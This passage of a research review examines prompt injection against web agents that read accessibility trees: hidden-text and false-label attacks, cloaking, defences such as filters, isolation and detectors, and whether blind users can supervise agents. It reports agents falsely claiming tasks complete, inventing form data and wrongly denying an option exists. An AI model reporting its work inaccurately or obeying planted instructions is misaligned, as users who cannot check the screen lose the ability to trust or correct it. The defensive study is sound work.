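Khodayari and colleagues then asked 13 models to summarise pages with 100 different injections. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The snapshots came from Playwright.

| Format | What it can contain | Model obeyed | Model failed to answer properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Text from the HTML, without markup | 3.9% | 0.7% |
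| HTML | Text, markup, comments and metadata | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | The HTML and the HTTP headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| Snapshot | Roles, names and text from the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |

Snapshots leave out text with `display:none`, but they normally keep white or covered text, without the style information that would reveal it as hidden. Any clues that it is hidden would have to come from roles and from the text's place on the page. This only partly supports the researchers' suggestion that snapshots are safer than plain text because they preserve clues about a page's structure, including what is visible.

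Another possible reason for the low rate is that some injections, such as those in HTTP headers, never reached the snapshot, so the models couldn't obey them. The paper does not report how many of the 100 injections were in each format. If only 30 were in the snapshots, for example, the models obeyed about 3.7% of the instructions they received, not 1.1%.

Missing text would also lower the plain-text rate, because plain text leaves out headers and comments too. It can explain the gap between the two formats only where an injection appeared in the plain text but not in the snapshot. This could happen with text hidden by `display:none`, but only about a tenth of the hidden HTML injections in the wider collection used that method or `visibility:hidden`. That is probably too few to explain why the plain-text rate is three and a half times as high, unless the 100 samples were unusual or the text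 extraction also kept the contents of scripts. Missing text therefore probably makes both formats look safer than they are, but some of the difference between them may be real. The researchers could settle this by searching each snapshot for its injection and recalculating the rate for those that contain it.

The 1.1% rate measures how models handle today's mostly crude injections in a simple task, not how often a skilled attacker could take control of an agent. In the collection, 99% of the injections openly told the model to abandon its task, an approach that did poorly in the tests by Korgul and colleagues. The models were also only summarising, so they had no opportunity to click a button or type a password.

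Model size clearly affected how often models obeyed injections. Small models obeyed 8% of the injections in plain text. The two closed models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, obeyed in 5 of their 800 runs across all formats. They pointed out the injection in a quarter of their runs, more often than the open models did. In six cases, however, a model identified the malicious instruction and still followed it.

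GPT-5.4 is the newest closed model in the experiments with published rates, and it is older than GPT-6-Astra, which scored well in the OS-Omni tests. Current models may resist attacks better, but the evidence is too mixed to predict this confidently. In the tests by Korgul and colleagues, the two models best at ordinary tasks had relatively low attack success rates. Liao and colleagues found the opposite in 2024. GPT-4V was the most capable model they tested and the easiest to exploit, partly because weaker models often failed to fill in any form correctly.

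### What have companies found in the field?

Google has also searched Common Crawl for known injection patterns. The archive covers two to three billion pages a month, excluding social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google found that most matches were educational material about prompt injection. It used Gemini and human reviewers to remove such false alarms, according to SecurityWeek. The remaining texts included pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, search engine optimisation, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks.

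Khodayari and colleagues cite Google's finding that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. A few were attempts to steal data, including one with instructions for the AI to email a computer's password file. But Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as saying it "did not observe significant amounts of advanced attacks". Google concluded that attackers had not yet used published research on a large scale.

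Security companies have found more ambitious examples. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes 22 techniques attackers had used to build and deliver injections. One page advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented comments. Hidden text told AI advertising reviewers that a compliance team had already approved the page. Unit 42 calls this the first reported real attack of its kind, but knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad checker.

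Forcepoint, another security company, found ten injections with goals such as committing financial fraud, destroying data and stealing the keys that give programs access to online services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* quotes a Forcepoint researcher who considers a browser AI that can only summarise pages a low risk. Zscaler documented two campaigns that pushed malicious sites up the search results so that agents would find them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports that one posed as software documentation to run a payment scam and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Both used style sheets to hide instructions from people. Depending on the style, the hidden text could still have been in the accessibility tree.

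These reports show that criminals are trying indirect prompt injection, but not how often it works. An injection on a public page is easy to find, but a successful theft happens inside somebody's agent, and the victim and the agent's developer may both fail to notice it. The security companies also sell protection against these attacks, so they have an interest in publicising the threat.

### Pages that only agents receive

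A site can also send agents a different page instead of hiding text, a technique called cloaking. The server checks each request for signs of an agent, such as its software's name, network address or behavior. It sends suspected agents a page with malicious instructions or false prices, and sends everyone else a harmless one.

Cloaking defeats several checks that might catch hidden text. The agent's browser builds both the tree and the screenshot from the malicious page, so comparing them shows no mismatch. A user who opens the same address to see what went wrong gets the harmless version. Search Engine Journal's argument that the tree leaves "nothing to cloak" also fails here, because the agent's browser and the user's browser may have received different pages.

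Khodayari and colleagues list cloaking as a limitation of their study, because a site could recognise Common Crawl's software and show it nothing suspicious. Some of the 1,583 injections that had disappeared by January 2026 could in principle have been cloaked. The team checked by hand, reopening pages in an ordinary browser window, but the paper gives no count of cloaked pages.

Researchers could measure cloaking by requesting the same addresses at the same moment with an ordinary browser and with several popular agents, then comparing the resulting trees. Advertisements, local prices and personal recommendations would cause many harmless differences, so researchers would have to filter these out and review the rest by hand. The requests would also need to come from the networks that real agents use, because a careful attacker could otherwise recognise the test.

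## Can agents distrust hidden text without losing the labels blind users rely on?

An agent could avoid many planted instructions by using a visibility filter, a program that removes or marks text a sighted person cannot see. However, developers use the same hiding styles to provide labels and messages for screen reader users, so a filter based only on visibility removes these too. Defences that consider a text's author or content can leave more of these labels and messages in place.

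### How does a visibility filter work?

The filter runs after the browser has built the page and before the model reads the snapshot:

1. It finds the element behind each piece of text in the tree.
2. It reads the element's position, size and computed style (the colours, font sizes and other values that apply once all the style sheets have taken effect).
3. It looks for signs of hiding, such as near-zero opacity, tiny text, a box one pixel wide, a position far off the page, or text in almost the same colour as its background.
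4. It asks the browser which element is on top at the text's position, to find text that something else covers.
5. It removes any text that fails a test, or passes it to the model marked as invisible.

Khodayari and colleagues, who used similar tests in their survey of injections, suggest that invisibility itself could help to detect attacks.

In *The Cognitive Firewall*, Lan and Kaul (2026) tested a simple filter as the first of three defences. The filter blocks the whole page, rather than just removing the hidden text, if it finds text with opacity below 0.1, a font size close to zero or a position outside the window. Pages that pass go to a language model that looks for manipulation and plans the agent's actions. A program then checks each planned request against a list of permitted sites, and blocks requests that would change or delete something when the user only asked for information.

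Lan and Kaul generated 1,000 samples, of which 678 were attacks. The filter stopped 89 attacks (13.1%), although 240 of the 678 relied on hidden text. The full system let through six (0.88%), so the other two defences provided most of the protection.

The filter may have performed poorly partly because some attacks placed text behind other layers, which the rule doesn't test for. The published algorithm also checks the style of only the element directly around the text. If an attacker put an instruction in a `span` inside a transparent `div`, the `span` would be invisible, but its own computed opacity would still be 1, so the filter would let it through.

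### What would the filter remove by mistake?

Lan and Kaul try to spare accessible pages by exempting `aria-label`, but this gives attackers a place to write instructions. Their example of malicious hiding is `left: -9999px`, which moves text off the left side of the page. The usual style for screen reader text, which web.dev recommends, does almost exactly this.

Here is part of a search page on which the class `visually-hidden` applies that style:

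```html
<a class="visually-hidden" href="#main">Skip to main content</a>
<label class="visually-hidden" for="q">Search this site</label>
<input id="q" type="text">
<button><svg>...</svg><span class="visually-hidden">Search</span></button>
<p class="visually-hidden" role="status">12 results found</p>
```

A sighted visitor sees a text box and a magnifying glass. The tree contains more:

```
link "Skip to main content"
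textbox "Search this site"
button "Search"
status "12 results found"
```

If a filter removed all the hidden text and any names that came from it, the agent would receive only this:

```
textbox
button
```

A filter as strict as the one Lan and Kaul describe could block this page because of the skip link alone. They report that their full system blocked 1.7% of harmless tasks, but they attribute this to the list of permitted sites. They give no false-alarm rate for the filter and no results for pages with screen reader text.

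A more thorough filter would catch more attacks but also make more mistakes. A contrast test, for example, could flag faint but readable text, which is common on ordinary home pages. Timing can cause errors too. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) describes pages on which a clock, ticker or counter changed after the software had read the page's code but before it took the screenshot. A filter that compared the two would find text in the code that was missing from the screenshot.

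*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for systems that look up documents for a model, includes test software that can strip out "risky attributes" as well as hidden and off-screen text, while keeping visible text. If a filter like this counted `aria-label` or `alt` as risky, icon buttons and images would lose their names even on a page with no hidden text.

### How many false alarms for each real attack?

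Even a filter that rarely makes mistakes would produce mostly false alarms on the web as a whole, because so few pages contain injections. The ratio depends on three numbers:

```
false alarms per real attack caught = f × (1 − p) / (d × p)

p = share of pages that contain an injection
f = share of clean pages that the filter wrongly flags
d = share of injections that the filter catches
```

Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about 1 in 124,000. A filter that caught every one of them but also flagged 1% of clean pages would flag about 12 million clean pages. A flagged page would then have less than a 0.1% chance of containing an injection.

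The figure of 9,676 is a lower bound. Attackers also choose their targets, so an agent that reads job applications or product reviews may meet injections far more often than a crawler that visits pages at random. The ratio changes quickly as injections become more common:

| Pages with an injection | False alarms per real one, if the filter flags 1% of clean pages and misses nothing |
|---|---|
| 1 in 124,000 | about 1,240 |
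| 1 in 1,240 | about 12 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 |

A filter that flags any invisible text would probably have a wrong-flag rate above 1%, because skip links and hidden labels are standard practice. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a scan of 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The scan found hidden text in 3.4% of them, even after ignoring markers that automated tools routinely leave. Nearly all of it was in HTML comments, which do not reach an accessibility tree, but the result suggests that hiding alone is weak evidence of an attack.

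Data from a working product show the same problem. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, started with pages that a browser agent had read for its users over about a year. The agent's classifier had flagged about 603,000 of them, and the researchers added a sample of pages that contained suspicious phrases. After the researchers removed duplicates, three AI models cast a total of six votes on each page. Only 58,036 of the 1.09 million pages (5.3%) received at least four votes for containing an injection. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, only about a tenth of its alarms were right.

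### Who is harmed when a filter is wrong?

Lan and Kaul base their filter on the principle that an agent should reason only about what its user can perceive. For a sighted user, that means the picture on the screen. A blind user perceives the page through the accessibility tree, which includes the hidden labels, so by the same principle an agent working for that user should keep the hidden text.

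Deivasigamani and colleagues also point out that hidden text in the tree may help an agent complete a task as well as mislead it. Suppose a blind shopper's screen reader announces the field "Search this site", and the shopper tells an agent to type "wool coat" there. Once a filter removes hidden text, the agent has no field with that name. It can guess the right field if the page has one text box, but not if it has five. The agent also can't report that the search found 12 results, because the filter removed that message too. A sighted user could glance at the screen and correct the agent, but the blind user would have to go through the page with a screen reader, which is the work the agent was supposed to save.

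Filters could also harm people who don't use agents. If agents refuse to use pages with hidden text, or a popular page checker marks those pages down, site owners will want to avoid this. The easiest way is to delete the text, which changes nothing a sighted owner can see but removes the label for every screen reader user. This risk is plausible but undocumented. It would probably be greater with a public score than with a filter inside one company's agent, because owners can only respond to a problem they know about.

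### Comparing names with visible labels

WCAG's rule that a control's name must contain its visible text, known as Label in Name, offers a way to find false labels without treating all hidden text as suspicious. An agent's harness could apply the same test before pressing a button:

| Button displays | Accessible name | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Add insurance" | "Continue without insurance" | Flagged |
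| "Insurance" | "Continue without insurance" | Passes, although it may mislead |
| "Add to basket" | "Add to basket, wool coat" | Passes, and helps a screen reader user |
| "Add to basket" | "Add to basket", followed by an attacker's instruction | Passes |
| An arrow | "Subscribe" | Not covered, because there is no visible text |

The check would catch hidden labels that simply replace the visible text, but not ones that add words to it. It also does nothing about instructions planted in ordinary text, such as the malicious coat review. Nobody has measured how many attacks it would prevent, or how many tasks an agent would fail to finish if it stopped at each mismatch.

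Such mismatches also occur without an attacker. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* used a crawler to search 38 live websites for cases where the page's code disagreed with the screen, including `aria-label` values that differed materially from the visible label. The researchers used these cases to test whether agents rely on the code or the screen, not to test a defence.

Still, a false alarm from this check does less harm than one from a visibility filter. A name that fails the rule already causes problems for people who use voice control, so a site owner who corrects it to satisfy a scanner also improves the page for them. The check doesn't affect skip links, status messages or the names of icon buttons.

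### Marking where text came from

A harness can also use spotlighting, which keeps all the text, including the labels, but marks it as page content so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. The mark can be special characters around the text, for example. But the tree does not record who wrote each piece of text, so the shop's own instructions and the attacker's review would get the same mark.

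*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) classes spotlighting as a defence that makes attacks less likely but offers no guarantee. The paper gives no success rate for spotlighting, but it cites a study of related defences that train models to separate instructions from data. In that study, attackers who adapted to a combination of two such defences got past it every time.

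### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Information-flow isolation goes further by preventing the model that chooses the actions from reading untrusted text at all. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent, Prudentia, that receives pages as accessibility trees. Their software replaces posts and other user-written content with named placeholders, but leaves the site's own buttons and text fields readable. For the coat page, the planner would receive something like this:

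```
ref=11 heading "Wool coat"
ref=12 text "Choose a size before adding to basket"
ref=13 text [REVIEW_1]
ref=14 text [REVIEW_2]
ref=15 button "Add to basket"
```

The planner can press the button without reading either review. If it needs information from a review, it can query a second model, which reads the text but cannot click anything. If the planner opens the placeholder itself, it can no longer take important actions without a person's approval.

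Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia with four models on WASP, a benchmark that plants instructions in copies of GitLab and Reddit. Without isolation, the models followed the planted instructions in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. With Prudentia, they never followed them, and they completed at least as many tasks in all eight comparisons because the instructions could no longer divert the planner from its task. However, the only tasks were upvoting a post and writing a comment, which don't require reading what someone else wrote. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, earlier isolation systems reduced task completion by up to 30%.

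In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) built ten websites and wrote 100 tasks, half of which required reading untrusted text. The second model could answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list, so it could not pass on a written instruction. Three agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. None of the strengthened WASP attacks used in a separate test succeeded.

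The guarantee from Nikolić and colleagues depends on an honest site owner and correct labels for the untrusted parts of each page. Labelling by hand took only 15 to 30 rules per site for GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. They report that a model can also infer the labels well, but when Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) tried the method with Qwen3.8-27B in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*, the model missed 44.1% of the untrusted free text.

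Seip and colleagues reverse the procedure: their software covers the whole screenshot and uncovers only the parts that meet its rules for trust. A model writes these rules from the page's accessibility tree, with every name and text replaced by its length so that an attacker's words cannot influence them. A later check can only remove trust. On one benchmark, this agent completed 86.2% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for an earlier system whose planner never sees the screen. No attack succeeded against either system.

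Isolation suits accessible pages better than a visibility filter because it sorts text by who controls it. It can keep a hidden "Search" label from the site's owner and mask a visible review from a stranger. The method of Seip and colleagues could also encourage good markup. It keeps part of the screen covered if that part has no matching element in the accessibility tree, so an agent can do less on a page with a poor tree.

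Some accessible content would still be hidden from the planner. A strict system might mask the image descriptions that users write for their own photos, because they are user content, and the labels from an accessibility overlay, because they come from an outside company. This matters less if the agent can still pass the text to its user. The agent that Seip and colleagues built can do this without the planner reading the text, so a blind user could still hear a review or an image description, but the basic version of the system by Nikolić and colleagues cannot return free text.

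Isolation doesn't solve the problem of false labels, because it treats the owner's own controls as trusted, including any false names. Comparing those names with the visible labels would catch some of the false ones, so the two defences complement each other.

### Can a detector recognise malicious text?

Detectors classify text by its content, so in principle they can accept a hidden label and flag a visible attack. Chen and colleagues trained a small model, BrowseSafe-Guard, on pairs of pages that differed only in whether they contained an injection. They compared it with general models given instructions for spotting attacks. The table shows the results for accessibility trees, with detection rates calculated from the paper's other figures.

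| Detector | Injections caught | Clean pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 92% | 5.8% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, set for fewer false alarms | 83% | 1.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 71.1% |

At the web-wide rate of 1 injection in 124,000 pages, even the setting that raised the fewest false alarms would raise about 1,800 for each injection it caught. BrowseSafe-Guard also did worse with accessibility trees than with HTML, where it wrongly flagged only 1.4% of clean pages.

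The researchers then used BrowseSafe-Guard to protect an agent that reads pages as simplified text. When the detector found an injection, it replaced the whole page with a notice. With this defense, the agent completed 91.2% of ordinary tasks, down from 97.9%. When attackers could revise each injection up to 64 times, the defense lowered the attack success rate only from 93.6% to 84.2%.

These results provide little evidence about hidden text, because the researchers checked that every injection also appeared in a screenshot. Only 136 of the 38,675 attacked pages had an injection classed as alternative text or ARIA. The paper also doesn't break down false alarms by how much screen reader text a clean page contained.

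Another kind of detector uses the internal activity of the agent's model. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activity of Qwen2.5-VL-7B as it read pages with and without injections. They scored the probe by how often it ranked an attacked page above a clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.998 on malicious banners in screenshots but only 0.705 on text added to the accessibility tree. To catch 95% of the additions to the tree, it would have flagged 75% of clean pages.

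Even the high score was misleading. The probe responded just as strongly to banners full of gibberish, so it had probably learned to detect added banners rather than malicious ones. It also rated harmless text of similar length, added to the tree, as more suspicious than the attack in 70% of cases. The test set had only 20 browsing sessions, and the lengths matched only roughly. Still, a probe that responds to extra text could raise a false alarm when a developer adds useful labels.

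### Which defences leave accessible pages intact?

The last column of this table is mostly inference, because none of these defences appears to have been tested on pages chosen for good accessibility.

| Defence | Measured protection | Cost in completed tasks | Likely effect on accessible content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility filter | Stopped 13% of attacks on its own | Not measured separately | Removes hidden labels, skip links and status messages, or blocks the page |
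| Label in Name check | None | None measured | Leaves hidden text alone and flags names that also fail voice-control users |
| Marking page text | No figure for trees in these studies | No figure in these studies | Keeps everything |
| Isolation | No successful attacks in the tests above | None on simple tasks, up to 30% in earlier systems | Keeps the owner's labels but may mask descriptions by users or overlays |
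| Page detector | Adaptive attacks fell from 94% to 84% | Fell from 98% to 91% | Blocks a whole page after a false alarm |
| Probe inside the model | Weak on text in the tree | Not measured | May react to added labels |

On this evidence, isolation is the best basis for protecting an agent that reads the tree, with a Label in Name check for the controls it is about to press. A harness could still use invisibility as a clue, keeping a short hidden name on a button but marking a hidden paragraph for closer inspection, since a control rarely needs a name that long. This would reduce the damage from false alarms, but it wouldn't make the agent secure, because attackers could write shorter instructions.

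A fair test would start with pages that blind people have already used successfully. Researchers would run the same agent with and without each defence and count the controls that lose their names as well as the tasks that fail. They would then plant instructions in the hidden labels, skip links and status messages of those pages, and measure how many attacks each defence stops for every useful label it removes.

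## Can a blind person supervise an agent that acts for them?

No technical defence stops every attack or mistake, so developers also rely on users to catch them. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three such safeguards in OpenAI's Operator. Users could watch it work in a live view and take over at any time, and it asked for confirmation before placing an order or sending an email. All three are harder to use without seeing the screen. The last column of the table is partly inference.

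| Safeguard | What a sighted user relies on | What a screen reader user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | A live picture of the page, with the agent's plan beside it | Short spoken reports of each action and whether it worked |
| Approving | A glance at the page to check the details | The details in the request itself, or a page that their own screen reader can read |
| Taking over | Seeing where the agent stopped | Hearing which page is open, where the keyboard focus is and what remains to be done |

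Supervision is imperfect even for people who can see the screen. Tang and colleagues exposed people to 16 manipulative designs, such as preselected consent boxes and hidden terms. People who supervised an agent avoided ten more often than people who worked alone, four equally often and two less often. But the supervisors looked mainly at whatever the agent had chosen. Eight described switching between the agent's plan and the page and often missing actions, and 13 had to guess the agent's reasons. A screen reader would make supervision harder because it cannot read out the plan and the page at the same time.

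*"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (Colazzo and Anzillotti, 2026) describes a man with very low vision using Perplexity's Comet by voice in May 2026. Comet gave no spoken or other non-visual feedback while it worked. During one long delay, he knew it was still working partly because he could make out a coloured animation on the screen. Comet also entered invented data in a form on a government website without asking him, and chose a product option without telling him there was a choice. He was still optimistic about such browsers. He was the only participant, and a technology expert who normally uses magnification instead of speech, so the study cannot show how common these faults are.

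### How differently do blind people and agents work?

Agents that take screenshots and click with a mouse work much as sighted people do. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues built the A11y-CUA dataset to measure how much this differs from the way blind people work. Eight blind or low-vision people and eight sighted people did the same 60 tasks on the researchers' Windows laptops, with 12 tasks in each of five categories: web browsing, system settings, document editing, media, and workflows that mostly combined several programs. The recordings cover 40.4 hours and 158,325 events, such as keystrokes, clicks and window changes.

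| Average | Sighted participants | Blind or low-vision participants |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 99% | 85% |
| Time per task | 92 seconds | 211 seconds |
| Mouse actions per task | 52 | 0 |
| Keyboard actions per task | 21 | 179 |
| Actions per second | 0.79 | 0.85 |

The blind and low-vision participants performed actions at about the same rate as the sighted ones but needed many more of them. About 72% of their keystrokes were Tab or arrow keys, which they used mainly to reach controls. Switching programs often reset the keyboard focus, so they had to find their place again. Someone who takes over from an agent would face the same problem. The participants also tended to repeat an action to confirm that it had worked, which is risky if the agent has just sent a payment.

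The researchers then gave the tasks to two AI models under three conditions:

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-32B | Claude's time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full screen, mouse and keyboard | 78.3% | 20% | 325 seconds |
| Full screen, keyboard only | 41.7% | 0% | 651 seconds |
| View magnified to 150%, mouse and keyboard | 28.3% | 0% | 1,072 seconds |

The keyboard-only condition imitates how a blind person gives commands but not how they perceive the computer, because the agent still received screenshots of the whole desktop. The screen reader NVDA was running, but the agent could not use its speech or the accessibility tree behind it. The magnified condition imitates a restricted view, though 150% is mild magnification. Its result is uncertain because the paper reports elsewhere that the agent completed only two of the 60 tasks in this condition, or 3.3%.

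The fall from 78% to 42% suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have been a poor guide to doing the tasks by keyboard. It doesn't measure how well agents serve blind people, because nobody supervised the agents in these tests and a blind user would have no reason to forbid an agent to use the mouse. Much stronger models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, have appeared since.

The agents often completed every step but the last, for example by changing a setting without pressing "Apply". This matters especially for supervision because, although the blind participants listened for confirmations such as "Saved", an agent that reports success anyway gives its user no reason to check.

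### How did agents do in blind people's everyday work?

In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on tasks that blind people chose themselves. Eight screen reader users installed the prototype, called OLLA, on their own Windows computers and used it for three weeks. They opened it with a keyboard shortcut and gave it commands in ordinary language. At each step, the model received a screenshot and the Windows accessibility tree. OLLA gave audio feedback after each action and when it finished the task.

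The participants gave 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs, most often Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. OLLA ran on GPT-5 during the three weeks, and the researchers later gave the same commands to four other models. Four people judged the results from the logs.

| Model | Completed | Partly completed | Share of steps done in partly completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% | 34.3% | 68.3% |
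| Claude Sonnet | 48.5% | 34.1% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 43.9% | 34.9% | 60.6% |
| UI-TARS | 39.8% | 34.2% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 37.9% | 33.3% | 53.0% |

GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet was not statistically significant. Partial failures can be harder to notice than complete ones. When a user asked for Arial in size 14, for example, an agent sometimes changed the font but not the size. In one Excel task, the agent did not detect that it had finished and kept adding new sheets.

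Agents also gave false reports. In one case, a user asked for custom margins in Word, and the agent wrongly said there was no such option. A sighted user might notice the option in the menu, but a blind user would have to search for it with a screen reader, and might not try after being told it doesn't exist.

The success rates cover only the tasks that participants were willing to hand over. Some would not hand over tasks involving banking, passwords or personal documents, and some stopped trying a type of task after repeated failures. One participant said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Others wanted to hear where they were and what they could do next, and then act for themselves.

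*From Struggle to Success* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents AskEase, an add-on for the NVDA screen reader that suggests keyboard steps for the user to carry out. It bases its suggestions on a screenshot, information about the screen's controls and the screen reader's recent speech. In a test, 12 screen reader users completed more unfamiliar tasks with AskEase than with their usual tools, and with less effort and frustration. Because users carry out the steps themselves, they hear each control before they press it and can stop before an important step, but they lose much of the speed that makes agents attractive.

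### Can an agent pause when the user has a choice?

In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four blind or low-vision people an open-source web agent for a week. Participants took 42 seconds per task with the agent and 217 seconds with a screen reader alone, and they completed 40% of tasks with the agent and 25% without it.

Participants could not rely on the agent's own reports. It reported 484 tasks as complete but had correctly completed only 189. Another 113 were clear failures. In the remaining 182, the agent went ahead without asking when the user had left out a detail, such as a travel date, or when several options matched the request. In follow-up interviews, which covered only a few tasks per person, the researchers found that participants had not known about the other options in 95% of such cases.

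Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that pauses at these points:

1. Before each action, the model answers questions about the task, such as whether several products match the request.
2. If the user has a choice to make but the model lacks the details to describe it, the agent first collects them from the page.
3. The agent then pauses, plays a sound and presents the options in a form with headings and labelled controls.
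4. Once the user has chosen, the agent continues. It plays different sounds for clicking, typing and success.
5. At the end, the user can ask a second model to check the result.

They compared Morae with Operator on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause:

| Measure | Morae | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Success when a pause was needed | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Success when no pause was needed | 44.8% | 55.5% |
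| Share of pauses that were correct | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| Share of needed pauses that the agent made | 69.8% | 59.1% |

About four in ten of Morae's pauses were unnecessary or came at the wrong moment, and it missed three in ten of the pauses it should have made. By these figures, Morae would complete more tasks than Operator only if at least 42% of tasks needed a pause. In the field study, about a third of the feasible tasks needed one. A user may still prefer Morae, because an unwanted pause usually does less harm than an unwanted purchase.

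Ten other blind or low-vision people tried nine tasks with each agent, and all preferred Morae. They completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae and 3.9 with Operator, although Morae took longer (129 seconds against 87). Operator ran in a remote browser and sent users pictures of the page, which their screen readers could not read, so they found it hard to check what the agent had done.

*Toward Independent Online Shopping of the Visually Impaired Through Voice-based Computer-Using Agent* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with Operator. Twelve Korean adults who were blind or had severe low vision shopped by voice while a person typed their words for the agent. The participants asked for double-checks before anything went into the basket, and worried that they could not verify what the agent told them about a product. They could handle about three options at a time.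 The study stopped before payment, so it did not test approval at the riskiest step.

### Who could notice an attack?

Morae pauses when a request is unclear, but an attacker's instruction can be clear. If the agent doesn't pause, the user has to notice the attack, and what they can notice depends on how the attack works. This table is inferred from how browsers build the accessibility tree.

| Attack | Sighted user looking at the page | Screen reader user reading the page |
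|---|---|---|
| Instruction in white or covered text | Sees nothing | Can hear it |
| Instruction in a visible review | Can read it | Can hear it |
| False accessible name on a button | Can see the real label | Hears the false name |
| Instruction in an HTML comment | Sees nothing | Hears nothing |

Blind users have an advantage in the first row, but only if they read that part of the page. Even someone who listens at 500 words a minute needs ten minutes to hear a 5,000-word page, and people hand tasks to agents partly to avoid this work. Those who open the page may jump between headings and skip the planted text, or mistake it for one of the stray labels they often hear.

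Blind people often recognise phishing emails by their odd wording, but they are already reading those emails. No published study appears to have tested whether they notice instructions planted for an agent.

A false accessible name is harder for a blind user to catch. If a button that adds insurance has the accessible name "Continue without insurance", an agent that presses it reports that name to the user, and a screen reader repeats it if the user checks the button. The user needs other evidence, such as the total in the basket.

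An agent's final summary can hide an attack too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes an agent whose user asks about urgent emails. A planted instruction makes the agent mark an email about an important deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary sounds normal, and a blind user is less likely than a sighted user to notice the omitted email in passing.

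Users may also blame themselves when something goes wrong. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), participants checked AI answers more carefully when the stakes were high, as with medicines, but they often blamed small errors on their own camera angle or lighting. A user who similarly blames an agent's strange behaviour on their own badly worded command may not suspect the web page.

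### What must an approval step tell the user?

An approval request is the best point at which to catch both mistakes and attacks, because the agent has stopped and the user is listening. The studies above suggest what it should contain. For the wool coat, its accessibility tree might look like this:

```
dialog "Approve payment"
    heading "Pay £84 to Northgate Coats?"
    text "One wool coat, size M, no insurance."
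    text "You did not give a size. The agent chose M."
    text "Delivery address: from your saved profile."
    button "Hear other sizes"
    button "Read the page"
    button "Cancel"
    button "Pay £84"
```

The heading comes first and contains the amount and the recipient, so a user who stops listening early still hears them. The next lines describe the purchase, the choice the agent made and the source of the address. From a similar line about the source, Comet's user would have learned that the data in his form was invented. "Read the page" opens the actual page so that the user's own screen reader can read it, which Operator's stream of pictures did not allow.

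Tang and colleagues want confirmations to cover more, including which parts of the page the agent inspected, which options it considered and which signs of manipulation it found. Reading all this aloud before every purchase would take too long. These details could go behind another button, except for warnings, which the user should hear first.

The harness should take the amount and the recipient from the order it is about to send, because a model controlled by an attacker could describe the payment falsely. The harness should also report any conflict between a button's accessible name and its visible label.

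How the request arrives matters as much as its wording. Keyboard focus has to move to the dialog so that the screen reader announces it, and the agent has to wait for an answer without a time limit. Afterwards, the user needs to hear whether the payment went through. If they cancel or take over, the agent should tell them what it has already done and leave the focus in a sensible place.

The agent must also make few requests for approval, or people will grant them out of habit. One of Morae's users suggested letting people choose how often the agent pauses. Peng and colleagues propose making it pause more readily for payments than for routine actions such as scrolling.

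No published test appears to show that a current product does all this for blind users. Operator and Comet both fell short in the studies above, though both may have improved since. Morae and OLLA give better feedback, but they are research prototypes, and their studies covered mistakes and unclear requests, not attacks.

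## What happens to assistive-technology users when websites try to keep agents out?

A disabled person can't use an agent on a site that blocks it, and the measures that block agents can also block disabled people. Many of these measures check whether a visitor behaves like a person with a screen and a mouse. Some agents don't, and neither do blind and low-vision people who work mainly with the keyboard, as those recorded by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues did.

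The table lists the main methods. In the last column, only the CAPTCHA entry is based on measured failure rates, and the others are inferences from how each method works.

| Method | Disabled people it can catch | Evidence of harm |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHAs | Blind, low-vision and deaf-blind people, and some people with cognitive disabilities | Measured in small studies |
| Scoring of mouse and keyboard behaviour | People who use a keyboard, switch, eye tracker or voice control | Plausible |
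| Hidden links and form fields | Screen reader users, if the trap is in the accessibility tree | Plausible |
| Scrambled markup | Screen reader users | Certain for some techniques, none for others |
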